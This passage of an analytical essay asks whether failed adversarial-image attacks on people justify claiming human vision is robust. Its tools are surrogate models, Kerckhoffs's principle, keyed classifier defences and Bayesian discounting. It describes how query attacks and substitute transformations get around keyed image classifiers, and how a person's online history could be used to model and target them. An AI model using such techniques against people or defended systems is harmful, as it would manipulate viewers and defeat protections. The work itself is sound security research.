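| Crocodile conjecture (1% per value) | at most 1% | at most 3.9 |
| Human faces altered towards monkey faces, highest noise level | 3.9% | 15.2 |
| Nine-category experiment, main budget | 7.7% | 30 |
| Brief-look experiment (32 steps) | at most 12.5% | at most 48.7 |
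| Two typical ImageNet photographs | about 34% | about 130 |

The distances in the table are all for a picture of this size. A larger picture with the same average change has a greater ℓ2 distance, so the percentages are safer for comparing experiments.

An alteration that uses the whole budget of 30 must change at least one value by at least 7.7%, however the attacker distributes it. This always exceeds the 1% limit, so the results at 30 are not evidence against the crocodile conjecture. Gaziv and colleagues also report the budget at which each method raised the chance of choosing the target category above 10%. For their most efficient surrogate, that budget was 9, more than twice the greatest distance the conjecture allows.

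Even a successful attack at an ℓ2 distance of 3.9 might not refute the conjecture, because the attacker has to keep the change to every value within the 1% limit. Guo and colleagues note that turning one pixel from black to white takes a distance of only √3, or about 1.73. Squared distances add up, and 3.9 squared is about 15, so the attacker could turn five black pixels white and leave the rest unchanged. Each of those pixels would exceed the limit a hundredfold.

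By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a budget of 30 can turn 300 pixels from black to white, enough for a solid patch about 17 pixels square. If the attacker changes values by only 0.3, the patch can be 57 pixels square, or about 6% of the picture, which is large enough to contain a small object.

### The goldfinch and the pineapple

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures was 19. When they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, the distance was 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that labeled every picture within 22 of the original as a hermit crab would mislabel the strawberry, and anyone who looked at the picture would see the mistake.

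The same thing can happen in any collection of pictures that contains small objects. A distance measure would prevent it if pictures with the same label were always closer together than pictures with different labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could classify a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A simple norm therefore can't guarantee that an alteration leaves a picture's content unchanged.

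They distinguish two ways in which a classifier f can fail on an altered picture:

$$\text{too sensitive:}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\ \text{ although }\ O(x+\delta)=O(x)$$

$$\text{too invariant:}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)\ \text{ although }\ O(x+\delta)\ne O(x)$$

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a model's excessive sensitivity. To test for excessive invariance, the researchers altered handwritten digits to look like other digits and showed them to 40 people. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.4, an automated method changed the label that people gave to 37% of the digits. One of the researchers, editing the images by hand, changed it for 88%.

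One network was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy at this budget, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the starting label stayed correct for every picture within the budget, even when people could see that the picture had become a different digit. Among the networks compared, those trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often on such pictures, and every robust network did worse than an undefended one.

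In this experiment people changed their answers while the network kept its own, and Tramèr and colleagues scored the people as right. People also changed their answers in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, but were scored as wrong. If the attacker really has turned the picture into one of a frog, "frog" is the correct answer, and a viewer who still said "dog" would be too invariant to changes in content. The 90% figure would then not refute the claim that human vision is robust, but the claim would cover only changes that leave a picture's content alone.

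The size of the changes an attacker may make doesn't determine whether people who relabel an altered image are mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their alterations of 32 steps per value preserved the class. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of the same size turned small photographs from one category into another, and other work in which 16 steps gave a cat the look of a patterned shower curtain. Both judgements can be right, because the result depends on how the attacker uses the allowed changes. The alterations in the brief-look experiment could be larger than those in the nine-category experiment, yet they changed far fewer answers.

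### What blending shows

Gaziv and colleagues' control conditions suggest a reply to Tramèr and colleagues. If a budget of 30 were simply large enough to change what a picture shows, cruder methods should have worked at 30 too. Random noise of that size raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Blending in a photograph of the target animal also failed at 30. It needed a budget of 47 to pass the 10% threshold, which the best surrogate passed at 9.

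Yuan and colleagues got similar results. In one control condition they blended monkey faces into human ones, and in another they used Photoshop to give the human faces wider mouths and narrower noses. People misclassified 2–6% of the pictures in these conditions, close to their error rate on unaltered faces. The Photoshop edits are an especially useful control because the researchers deliberately added features of the target category, although they tested these edits only at the middle noise level.

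The noise result doesn't count against Tramèr and colleagues, who argued that a norm does not measure content because noise as large as the pineapple was invisible. The blending result is more relevant, but blending is an inefficient way to add an object. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 takes the dog less than a quarter of the way to the frog, leaving a faint frog spread over a mostly intact dog. The pineapple took a smaller budget because the change was concentrated where the bird had been. Gaziv and colleagues did not try pasting in a small frog at the same budget, which would have been a fairer test of the argument.

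The 70% success rate when starting from random noise supports the view that the alterations added real content. Since the noise contained no dog to misperceive, the network must have produced something that people recognised as the target. An attacker who can draw a recognisable animal on noise can probably draw at least parts of one on a photograph of a dog.

Many of the altered pictures may have contained features of both animals, so the failure of blending doesn't show that the viewers were mistaken. Gaziv and colleagues found that their method could combine recognisable features of two target categories in one picture, and that viewers divided their answers between the two. Each viewer could press only one of nine buttons, so someone who saw a dog with a frog's skin couldn't report it.

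## Is the brain's wiring more like a secret key or a secret design?

Someone who believes in human robustness could still defend that view even if viewers are mistaken when they call an altered dog a frog. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to keep a key secret. If a person's wiring is a kind of key, it is fair to test people against attackers who lack it, and those attackers' failures count as evidence of robustness. If the wiring is part of the design, a fair test would give it to the attackers.

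The answer depends on whether the brain's wiring meets the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret. A defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and attackers must not be able to extract any of it with queries.

A person can't replace their brain's wiring after discovering that an attacker has a good model of their visual system. Practice can change how someone sees, but slowly. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the monkey needed a month of rewarded training to resist one kind of altered face, which is more like fixing a single weakness than changing a key.

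The wiring is not safe from extraction either. Surrogate models fitted to neural responses or to people's answers already partly predict how viewers respond, and the condition allows no information to leak.

Shannon let a codebreaker's uncertainty about the cipher count as part of the key, and in that sense everything unknown about the brain might count too. But he was describing what the enemy doesn't know, and calling the unknown part a key doesn't let anyone change it after a leak.

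### Fixed quirks and fresh noise

Carlini and colleagues give an example of a bad secret, a single random vector that the defender adds to every output of a network. Suppose GoogLeNet scores the panda picture 0.9 for "panda" and 0.1 for "gibbon", and its owner secretly adds 0.3 to the panda score and subtracts 0.2 from the gibbon score. An attacker who expects 0.9 and 0.1 but sees 1.2 and −0.1 can find the secret by subtraction after one query, then use it to recover the original scores for every later picture.

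If the owner draws new numbers for each picture, the same subtraction reveals only numbers the system will not use again. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept fresh randomness, provided the attacker knows how the system draws it.

Human vision has both kinds of secret. Neurons are noisy, and even an attacker with a wiring diagram could not predict exactly how one will respond next time, so a fair test of human robustness can leave this noise in place. Colour blindness, by contrast, is fixed. On one plate of the Ishihara colour test, most people read an 8, while people with a red-green deficiency typically read a 3. A single answer can reveal the deficiency, and the viewer can't get rid of it.

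Noise may be a legitimate secret, but it is a weak one, because an attacker can average it out. Veerabadran and colleagues measured a 2-point bias in people's choices with their smallest alterations. After n choices between two pictures, the standard error of the percentage is about 50/√n points, so an attacker needs about 2,500 choices for the bias to be twice the standard error. One volunteer couldn't make that many choices in an afternoon, but a popular website could collect them in minutes.

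Noise can even help an attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomised defences can be less secure than their deterministic counterparts. Suppose an altered picture fools a randomised classifier on one occasion in ten. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

$$1-0.9^{\,n}$$

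which is 88% after 20 attempts. A deterministic classifier that resists the picture once will resist it every time. The formula assumes independent attempts, which is doubtful for people, since they may remember what they saw before.

### Classifiers with real keys

Some researchers have given classifiers a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. In *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) assume an attacker who knows the system's architecture, has its training and test data, and can see its output for any picture, but does not have the key. In the simple version they tested, the key sets a random rearrangement of the input, and the network learns to classify the rearranged data. This version resisted most of the well-known attacks of the time.

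*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) claims to meet both conditions. The defender can switch to a new key by retraining the network, and the paper states that nobody can extract the key from the training data or the model.

Later attackers got around such keys without finding them. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) divided each picture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled the 768 values in every block in an order set by the key. There are 768! such orders, far more than the 26! keys of a scrambled alphabet. They attacked the classifiers on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 steps. The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier still got right.

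| Classifier | No attack | Most damaging gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One key | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed networks, all used each time | 98.27 | 98.18 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed networks, three or four picked at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |

The key stopped the gradient attacks because the attacker could not compute a useful gradient without it. The query attack used only the classifier's answers, so it did not need the key. With a good cipher, an attacker cannot practically read the message without the key. But a classifier returns an answer to anyone who submits a picture, so an attacker can find its mistakes without learning the key.

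The random selection in the last row helped a lot, but the 76.50% is probably too high. Iijima and colleagues used a standard set of attacks, none of which was designed to average over the selection. Athalye and colleagues used attacks of that kind against earlier randomised defences. The gradient attacks also did no damage to this classifier while the query attack did some, which is suspicious.

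Another way round a key is to replace the part of the system that uses it. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, assume that the attacker knows the classifier f and its weights θ̂, but not the key, so they can't carry out the secret transformation of the picture. The attacker trains a substitute transformation h, with adjustable parameters ψ, until the classifier gives correct answers again:

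$$\psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[J\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here J is the usual loss, and the average is over labelled training pictures. The attacker then computes gradients through the substitute and tries the altered pictures on the real system. This attack defeated an existing key-based defence that researchers had assumed was robust. Rusu and colleagues' defence, which has a 64-bit key, held up better, but they do not claim it is robust.

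These results further weaken the comparison between wiring and a key. An attacker only needs to build something that responds to pictures enough like a person does, without recovering that person's wiring. So even if the wiring met both of Carlini's conditions, keeping it secret might not protect the viewer.

### What viewers share and what they don't

A vendor can give different customers different keys. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that watches for unusual activity inside a network, with a key that determines which activity it checks. According to the paper, a vendor could sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, so that attacks developed on the first would not work on the second. Iijima and colleagues report that alterations transfer poorly between vision transformers with different keys.

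People don't have this protection against the strongest attacks found so far. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers using a surrogate model that wasn't fitted to any of them, so the attack must have exploited something most viewers share. In this respect, the shared part of human vision is like the design of a mass-produced lock, because anyone who learns to open one can open the rest.

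Viewers also differ, and the differences look more like keys because an attacker has to learn them separately for each person. To measure how much they matter, researchers could fit an alteration δᵢ to viewer i and then show the same picture to viewer j:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{P(j\text{ gives the attacker's answer to }x+\delta_i)}{P(i\text{ gives the attacker's answer to }x+\delta_i)}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean the attack exploited a shared weakness, and a ratio near 0 would mean it exploited a peculiarity of viewer i. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for small changes to photographs.

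The closest example is an experiment in which Wei and colleagues designed digits to make pairs of viewers disagree. Fitting a model to each person produced small gains. In their main data set, adding a person's own answers improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people, so the differences are real and an attacker can extract them. But this helped much less than training on everyone's answers together, and it helped mainly on the most ambiguous digits.

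The same seems to be true of faces. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) collected 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 generated faces with ambiguous expressions. It proposes that people draw the boundaries between emotions in different places.

Individual variation makes a weak key. A good key can't be guessed from other people's keys, but viewers agree so often, as in Reznik and colleagues' experiment, that one person's answers are a good guide to another's.

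This could change with better attacks. A surrogate that isn't fitted to a particular person will mostly find weaknesses that people share, so the evidence so far is bound to make individual weaknesses look unimportant. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each biological visual system may have its own vulnerabilities, hidden because it is so hard to target one observer. The networks in their study give some idea of what such weaknesses might look like. Each network matched people's answers 64.6–72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make other networks disagree, but only about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. Some of that drop follows from the test's design, but the pictures also seem to have exploited faults specific to the networks they targeted.

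### Learning one person from their history

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the brief-look experiment and the later one with unlimited time, worries about attacks on individuals. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he said he wouldn't stand a chance against a system that could generate video, audio and text aimed at "my particular brain from my history of online interactions". He expected that it could make him addicted or outraged, or get him to buy any given brand of soda.

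In a threat model, such a history is a log of queries and answers. Sohl-Dickstein mentions sometimes scrolling through Twitter for two hours. At one post every five seconds, he would give 1,440 responses, about three times as many as Wei and colleagues collected from each person before fitting a model to them. Each response is less informative, because someone who pauses at a post hasn't said what they saw in it. But the log keeps growing for years, and whoever owns it can choose what to show the person next. If the log leaks, the person can close the account but can't change their brain, so the log could still be used against them.

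His evidence does not show that such attacks would work. It came from Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest alterations, which barely swayed people's choices and were the same for everyone. The effects he fears also go well beyond mistaking one object for another. A system that generates whole videos is not limited to small alterations, and it could outrage someone without making them misperceive anything. His concern is better supported as a claim about extraction, since ordinary use of a website supplies the kind of data an attacker would need to model one person.

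### The case for obscurity

Security researchers have not always dismissed obscurity. Saltzer and Schroeder make the classic case against it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They say that a design should not be secret, because many reviewers can examine an open design without weakening it, and because nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. But they call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. They also discuss the work factor, a principle from physical security that is more favorable to obscurity. It compares the effort needed to break a system with the attacker's resources.

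Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. It might be adequate against someone who types one guess every five seconds, because trying them all would take more than 26 days. A computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second.

By this standard, the brain looks well protected, since repeating Guo and colleagues' procedure on one person could take 1,000 sessions. Yet Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computers. An attacker often has to look for a flaw instead of working through a list of possibilities, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. The same is true of attacks on human vision. Gaziv and colleagues made their attack far stronger by switching to an adversarially trained surrogate, and they needed no more data from viewers to do it. An estimate of the work factor based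 on the ordinary network would have been far too high.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to reconcile the computer scientist's slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." He asks how much disclosing a weakness would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Open-source programmers assume that attackers gain little while defenders learn what to fix. An army is usually in the opposite situation, because disclosure informs the enemy, and its own side can learn of the weakness through the chain of command without public disclosure.

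Human vision is closer to the army's case. Attackers could learn something new from a published weakness, and viewers can't install a repair, although a website might be able to filter out the altered pictures. This is some reason to keep particular attacks secret. But Swire adds that secrecy works best against a first attack and poorly when attackers can probe cheaply and repeatedly. Probing people is slow and expensive for a laboratory that pays volunteers but cheap for a company that already shows pictures to millions of people and records what they do, so obscurity protects people better from the laboratory.

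Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questions Kerckhoffs's principle itself. A child-proof lock usually has no key and works only because toddlers don't understand the mechanism. Modern cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power but will think of any feasible attack. Pavlovic wants designers to account for attackers' limited ingenuity too. He defines a logical distance D(S, A), roughly the time the shortest possible program takes to derive an attack A from a description of the system S. If this distance is large for every attack, the system may be safe in practice even though the attacks would be easy to run once written.

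His argument doesn't fit the brain very well. For a neural network the distance is small, because a few lines of code can turn its parameters into an attack. It would probably be small for the brain too if anyone had a complete description that a computer could simulate. People are protected now because nobody has S, and Pavlovic accepts that hiding a design is usually a poor defence. He points out that a disguised program still has to run, so it is much harder to conceal than encrypted data. A visual system also has to keep working, and each response to a picture reveals a little about it. Brains have been far harder to reverse engineer than software, but that reflects the limits of today's methods.

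The newest reply to the case for obscurity is Park and Park's *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026). It models well-meaning and malicious hackers who choose between open systems, which are free to examine, and closed ones, which are not. Well-meaning hackers report flaws so that someone can fix them, while malicious ones exploit them and usually stand to gain more.

Suppose a flaw is worth 1 to a well-meaning hacker and 10 to a malicious one of equal skill, and examining the closed system takes effort equivalent to 3. The well-meaning hacker would lose by examining the closed system, so they choose the open one. The malicious hacker expects 5 from competing for the flaw in the open system but 10 − 3 = 7 from having the closed one to themselves, so they choose the closed one. The extra effort therefore deters only the hacker who would have reported the flaw. Park and Park prove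 that, with enough hackers and under realistic conditions, malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones.

Their proof doesn't settle the question for human vision, because the advantage of openness depends on repairing the flaws that people find. A well-meaning researcher who finds a picture that fools nearly everyone has no manufacturer to report it to. But the selection effect could still operate, because studying viewers closely is expensive and the organisations most willing to pay may be those that expect to profit from influencing them.

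### A secret that nobody keeps

All these arguments depend on someone deciding whether to reveal the design, but nobody decided to hide the brain's wiring. Kerckhoffs's objection that too many people must hold a copy of a secret design doesn't apply either, since nobody holds a copy of the visual cortex's design.

Ordinary secrecy also gives the defender an advantage, since the owner of a secret system knows how it works and can look for its weaknesses. People don't have this advantage when someone attacks their vision, because they can't inspect their own wiring. An attacker with a good surrogate model may even predict their mistakes better than they can. Ignorance of the brain has therefore prevented both attacks and the kind of review that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from an open design.

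But if an attacker lacks a network's parameters, a failed attack is equally uninformative whether the owner hid them or nobody ever measured them. Our ignorance of the brain can therefore count as obscurity even if nobody intended it.

Saltzer and Schroeder list ignorance, alongside contracts and barbed wire, among the outside protections that a computer system may rely on. They note that in some settings, a lack of knowledge about computers was enough to protect the information stored in them. Nobody had hidden that knowledge, but most people in 1975 didn't have it, and the protection weakened as more of them learned. The protection that ignorance of the brain provides is likely to weaken in the same way, because neuroscientists publish better models of vision for reasons unrelated to attacks, and an attacker can use those models as surrogates for the brain.

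## Should claims of human robustness be discounted, and by how much?

The case for discounting claims of human robustness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim that a system is robust counts only if the system has withstood attackers who know how it works.
2. People have faced only attackers who do not know how human vision works.
3. So we should discount the claim that people see robustly.

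Premise 2 is close to the truth, but it treats an attacker's ignorance as all or nothing. An attacker with an adversarially trained surrogate knows something about human vision, and that was enough for Gaziv and colleagues to change about 90% of people's answers. Premise 1 is more doubtful because it comes from a rule for people who design systems, and nobody designed human vision.

### A rule for designers and a rule of evidence

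Kerckhoffs was advising a war ministry on which ciphers to accept. Accepting a weak cipher may lose the ministry an army, which is far worse than rejecting a sound one and having to adopt another. So the ministry can sensibly give no credit to a cipher that has withstood only codebreakers who didn't know how it worked. Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system partly because it is pessimistic. But an assumption can be prudent to design for and still be too pessimistic to believe, as when an engineer builds a bridge to carry twice the heaviest load she expects.

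Pavlovic pairs Kerckhoffs's principle with what he calls the Fortification Principle, that a defender has to defend against every line of attack while an attacker needs only one. Both principles concern what a defender should prepare for. To judge whether human perception is robust, we need the probability that it has a weakness, which neither principle gives.

Carlini and colleagues nevertheless want informed attackers even in comparisons between people and machines, because an attack that ignores how the target works gives a poor estimate of its maximum vulnerability. This point about evidence supports a weaker version of premise 1: the more likely an attack was to find a weakness if there was one, the more its failure counts as evidence of robustness. On this version, a failed uninformed attack is still some evidence, though usually not much.

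### What a failed attack is worth

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, compares looking for security flaws in software to fishing, with the tester's tools as the net. He thinks any tool will miss some flaws but that the tools are still useful. By the same comparison, finding no flaws is good evidence that there are none only if the tools are able to catch them.

Let W be the hypothesis that some small alteration would make people misidentify a picture. Let p be the probability of W before an attack, and d the probability that the attack would succeed if W were true. If W is false, the attack is bound to fail. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of W after a failed attack is

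$$P(W\mid\text{failure})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose p, the probability that human vision has the weakness, is 50%. This is like having 200 equally plausible accounts of human vision, 100 with the weakness and 100 without. If an attack that would find the weakness 10% of the time fails, it rules out 10 of the 100 accounts with the weakness. That leaves 90 with it and 100 without, so the probability of a weakness falls to 90/190, or 47%. If an attack that would find it 90% of the time fails, only 10 accounts with the weakness remain, and the probability falls to 10/110, or 9%.

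The figures are invented, but they show how large a discount can be. If attacks succeed or fail independently, the weak attack must fail about 22 times to bring the probability down to 9%, because 0.9²² is about 0.1. Each failure therefore counts for about 1/22 as much as a failure of the strong attack, a discount of about 95%.

Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because attacks computed on similar networks tend to miss the same weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warn against running many nearly identical attacks for this reason. Suppose a weakness has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, there is an 80% chance that no attack computed on a certain kind of network can find it, and a 20% chance that each such attack finds it half the time. A single attack still has a 10% chance of finding an existing weakness (0.2 × 0.5). But however many of these attacks fail, the probability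 that the weakness exists never drops below 0.8/1.8, or 44%.

The result also depends on the starting probability.

| Probability of a weakness before the attack | After a failure by an attack that finds it 10% of the time | After a failure by an attack that finds it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 47% |

People disagree about what starting probability to give the claim that humans have adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with this many inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it generalises imperfectly to noisy or naturally varying pictures. People do make mistakes on such pictures, so this argument supports a high probability. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that a tiny alteration can't change an object's shape very much, which supports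 a low one.

Nobody knows d for small-budget attacks on people, but one experiment gives a rough value for a large budget. At a budget of 30, Gaziv and colleagues' ordinary network missed nearly all the effective alterations that their adversarially trained one found, so d was close to zero for the ordinary network. d may be different for smaller alterations, but this result is a reason to give little weight to failed attacks that used ordinary networks.

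### "People are hard to attack today"

Attackers' ignorance is no reason to discount a claim that human perception resists attacks in practice. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, such passwords, and a computer trying a million a second would get through them in about five minutes. His experience is good evidence that the account was safe in practice, but not that the password could have withstood a determined attack.

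The claim needs to specify how large a change to the picture is allowed. At a straight-line distance of 30, it is already false against an attacker with modest equipment. Gaziv and colleagues needed about eight days on four graphics processors to train a robust network, and then at most five minutes on one processor to produce 100 altered pictures. For changes of 2 steps per value, the claim has held so far, since the best published attack shifted people's choices by only 2 percentage points.

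The discount should also depend on how long the claim is meant to hold. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), all security claims have a lifetime, because each one is relative to a model of possible attacks that may later need refining. The claim that people are hard to attack with small changes needs almost no discount for the next year, but a much larger one for the next twenty, since surrogate models of vision are likely to improve.

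### "No small change fools people"

The claim that human perception is robust is about the worst case, so failed attacks by uninformed attackers support it very weakly. On the illustrative figures above, we should discount this evidence by about 95%, or more if the attacks all missed the same weaknesses.

A long record of survival is weak evidence of security if few people have tried hard to break the system. Böhme gives the example of a recent hacking contest in which one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, which experts had been working to secure for years. Researchers have made far fewer attempts to find small alterations that fool people, and they have had much worse information about the target.

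Böhme concludes that we must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. That is a sensible policy for someone who maintains a browser, but it would be too strong a conclusion about human vision. Discounting a failed attack reduces the support for the claim that no weakness exists, without adding evidence that one does. Someone who thinks a weakness is 50% likely and then sees a weak attack fail should lower that estimate slightly, to 47% for example, rather than raise it to 90%.

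The argument from shape, whatever its other gaps, escapes this discount because it does not rest on failed attacks.

### "People resist better than machines"

Much of the apparent gap between people and machines comes from comparing white-box attacks on networks with transfer attacks on people, and we should heavily discount that comparison. But experimenters can also attack networks without access to their internals, which gives defenders of human robustness a good reply.

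Gaziv and colleagues call transfer attacks on both networks and people the fairest comparison available, since nobody can make a white-box attack on a person. They computed alterations on one ordinary ResNet-50 and found that a second, with a different random starting point, was highly sensitive to them, while people were hardly affected. Veerabadran and colleagues' figures for changes of 2 steps, 85.3% for a network and 52% for people, also come from transfer attacks on both, so unequal access can't explain either difference.

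Inattention can't explain much of the effect's small size either. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people who aren't looking at the pictures choose at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. But even if participants had guessed on half of all trials, the rate on the other half would have been only 54%.

The best answer to the reply is that equal access does not make the surrogate equally good for both targets. A network is usually a better surrogate for another network than for a brain. For a small alteration of length ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, the target's score changes by approximately

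$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here w is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. The length of w measures how vulnerable the target is to the best possible small alteration, and cos θ measures how closely the surrogate's gradient matches that alteration's direction. Suppose a network and a person both have a gradient of length 10, and the alteration has length 1. If cos θ is 0.8 for the network and 0.05 for the person, their scores change by 8 and 0.5. The person appears sixteen times as robust, although the two are equally vulnerable. But the experimenter would see the same numbers if cos θ were 0.8 for both and the person's gradient had a length of 0.625.

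Changing the surrogate can help tell these explanations apart. If people were insensitive, a better surrogate would not help much. But when Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, the alterations needed to disrupt people were only about twice as large as those needed to disrupt the surrogate's sibling to the same degree. So a poor fit between surrogate and people explains much of the original gap, at least for large alterations. The comparison is imperfect because the sibling was also adversarially trained, which made it harder to disrupt than an ordinary network.

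Reznik and colleagues found some evidence that networks are not always better surrogates for each other than for people. On their generated pictures, the 17 robust networks not used to make them agreed with one another 67.2% of the time and with people 67.3% of the time. But these pictures were very unlike ordinary photographs, and two systems can agree on a label without being vulnerable to the same small alteration. The two ordinary networks in Gaziv and colleagues' comparison were also much more alike than these 17, because they shared an architecture and training method.

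Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and networks that may explain people's weak response: people learn from richer data, use vision for many purposes, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback and sideways connections in the brain. Other researchers have found that giving networks more of each makes them more robust. This gives us a reason to expect people to be more robust than ordinary networks, even without evidence from failed attacks on people. But the same differences make ordinary networks poor surrogates for people, so they probably make both terms in the formula smaller.

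A better comparison would match the quality of the surrogate as well as the attacker's access. An experimenter could look for a network whose answers the surrogate predicts just as accurately as it predicts people's, then attack both the network and the people. This would still be imperfect, because Prince and colleagues found that two surrogates predicted neurons equally well but differed greatly in how well they controlled them.

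The claim that people are more robust than ordinary networks deserves a moderate discount. The evidence at equal access supports it, and there are independent reasons to expect it, but the measured size of the gap is unreliable. The claim that people are more robust than adversarially trained networks deserves a much larger discount, because the twofold difference comes from a test in which the network was almost a copy of the surrogate, and Guo and colleagues found no such advantage in monkey neurons.

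### Why alterations transfer at all

Transfer also provides an argument for human robustness. If the same alteration affects systems with very different designs, the cause is more likely to be something that any system learns as it becomes good at interpreting pictures than an accident of one system's wiring. On this view, an alteration that fools people will tend to contain something meaningful, such as a hint of fur on an aeroplane, and meaningless specks are unlikely to make people see whatever an attacker wants.

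Some evidence suggests that people and networks are sensitive to the same patterns in images. Veerabadran and colleagues found that attacks made with either of two network designs could influence people, so they attributed the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images rather than to similar wiring. The pictures that swayed people most also tended to sway a network not used in the attack, though the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in three experiments). The shared patterns need not be meaningful to a viewer. They cite a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on features that predict an object's category without causing it, and people may be slightly sensitive to some of the same features.

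The monkey experiment could instead mean that individual brains have their own weaknesses, which can be triggered by pictures that look meaningless to everyone else. In a forum thread named after Guo and colleagues' paper, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, one commenter discusses pictures of dogs altered to make a monkey's neurons respond as they would to a pressure gauge. The commenter points out that the pictures look nothing like pressure gauges to people, and presumes that the attack works only on that monkey. Guo and colleagues also report that the pictures that drove a neural site most strongly usually did not resemble the categories it normally preferred.

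But Guo and colleagues recorded from only one monkey, so nobody knows whether the pictures would have worked on another. They also note that neuroscientists no longer think of single neurons in this area as detectors of particular objects. A site that responds strongly to pressure gauges may be responding to a curve or texture in them, and the altered dog could contain that feature without looking like a gauge to the monkey either.

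Another commenter bets that the macaque would identify the picture correctly if it had more than 100 milliseconds to look, but the monkey was never asked to report what it saw. In people, Gaziv and colleagues' attacks still worked at 800 milliseconds, though those attacks altered the images much more.

The two readings are compatible if people have both shared and private weaknesses, since attacks not fitted to a particular person would mainly reveal the shared ones. The argument from shared features is therefore a reason to start with a lower probability that one meaningless alteration fools nearly everyone. It has little bearing on alterations fitted to one person, and it does not make a failed attack more informative.

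### What would lift the discount?

A believer in human robustness could object that the discount can never be lifted, because a sceptic can explain every failed attack on people by saying that the attacker did not know enough. Herley shows that this is a general problem in security. A successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it will never fail, so nobody can refute the claim that it is insecure.

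Herley adds that nobody can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary for security, because that would require a system that lacks the precaution and is known to be secure. New information can therefore justify adding precautions but never removing them. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes how, in practice, this makes security controls easy for organisations to add and hard to remove.

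The objection succeeds against premise 1 as stated at the start. That premise credits robustness only if it survives informed attackers, and no observation of people could show that this condition is too strict. The weaker version withstands the objection better because it concerns the chance that an attack would find a weakness, which researchers can investigate. Herley also notes that a claim becomes testable if it names a time interval or a defined goal. For the discount, the goal could be that attacks stop improving as the attacker's model of the viewer improves.

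Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for attacks on networks. The tester doubles the number of steps in the attack and sees whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the attack had not finished, and its earlier failures meant little. For people, the researchers could instead double the amount of data used to fit the surrogate to the viewer. Let S(n) be the share of answers that an attack changes at a fixed budget when the surrogate has learned from n responses. The discount should shrink if

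$$S(2n)-S(n)\approx 0$$

over several doublings while S remains low. If S levels off at a high value instead, people are vulnerable at that budget and there is no robustness left to discount.

In the monkey experiment, the attack became 2.7 times as strong with five times the data, and there is no sign that it had stopped improving. If the growth was steady, each doubling of the data made the attack about 1.5 times as strong.

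A plateau in attack strength could also be misleading, because attacks will stop improving if the surrogates do. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026) cites evidence that networks that perform better at their tasks are no longer better models of the visual system and have started to become worse ones. Researchers also can't rely on greater robustness to produce a better surrogate. Among the 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, those that scored higher against a standard attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

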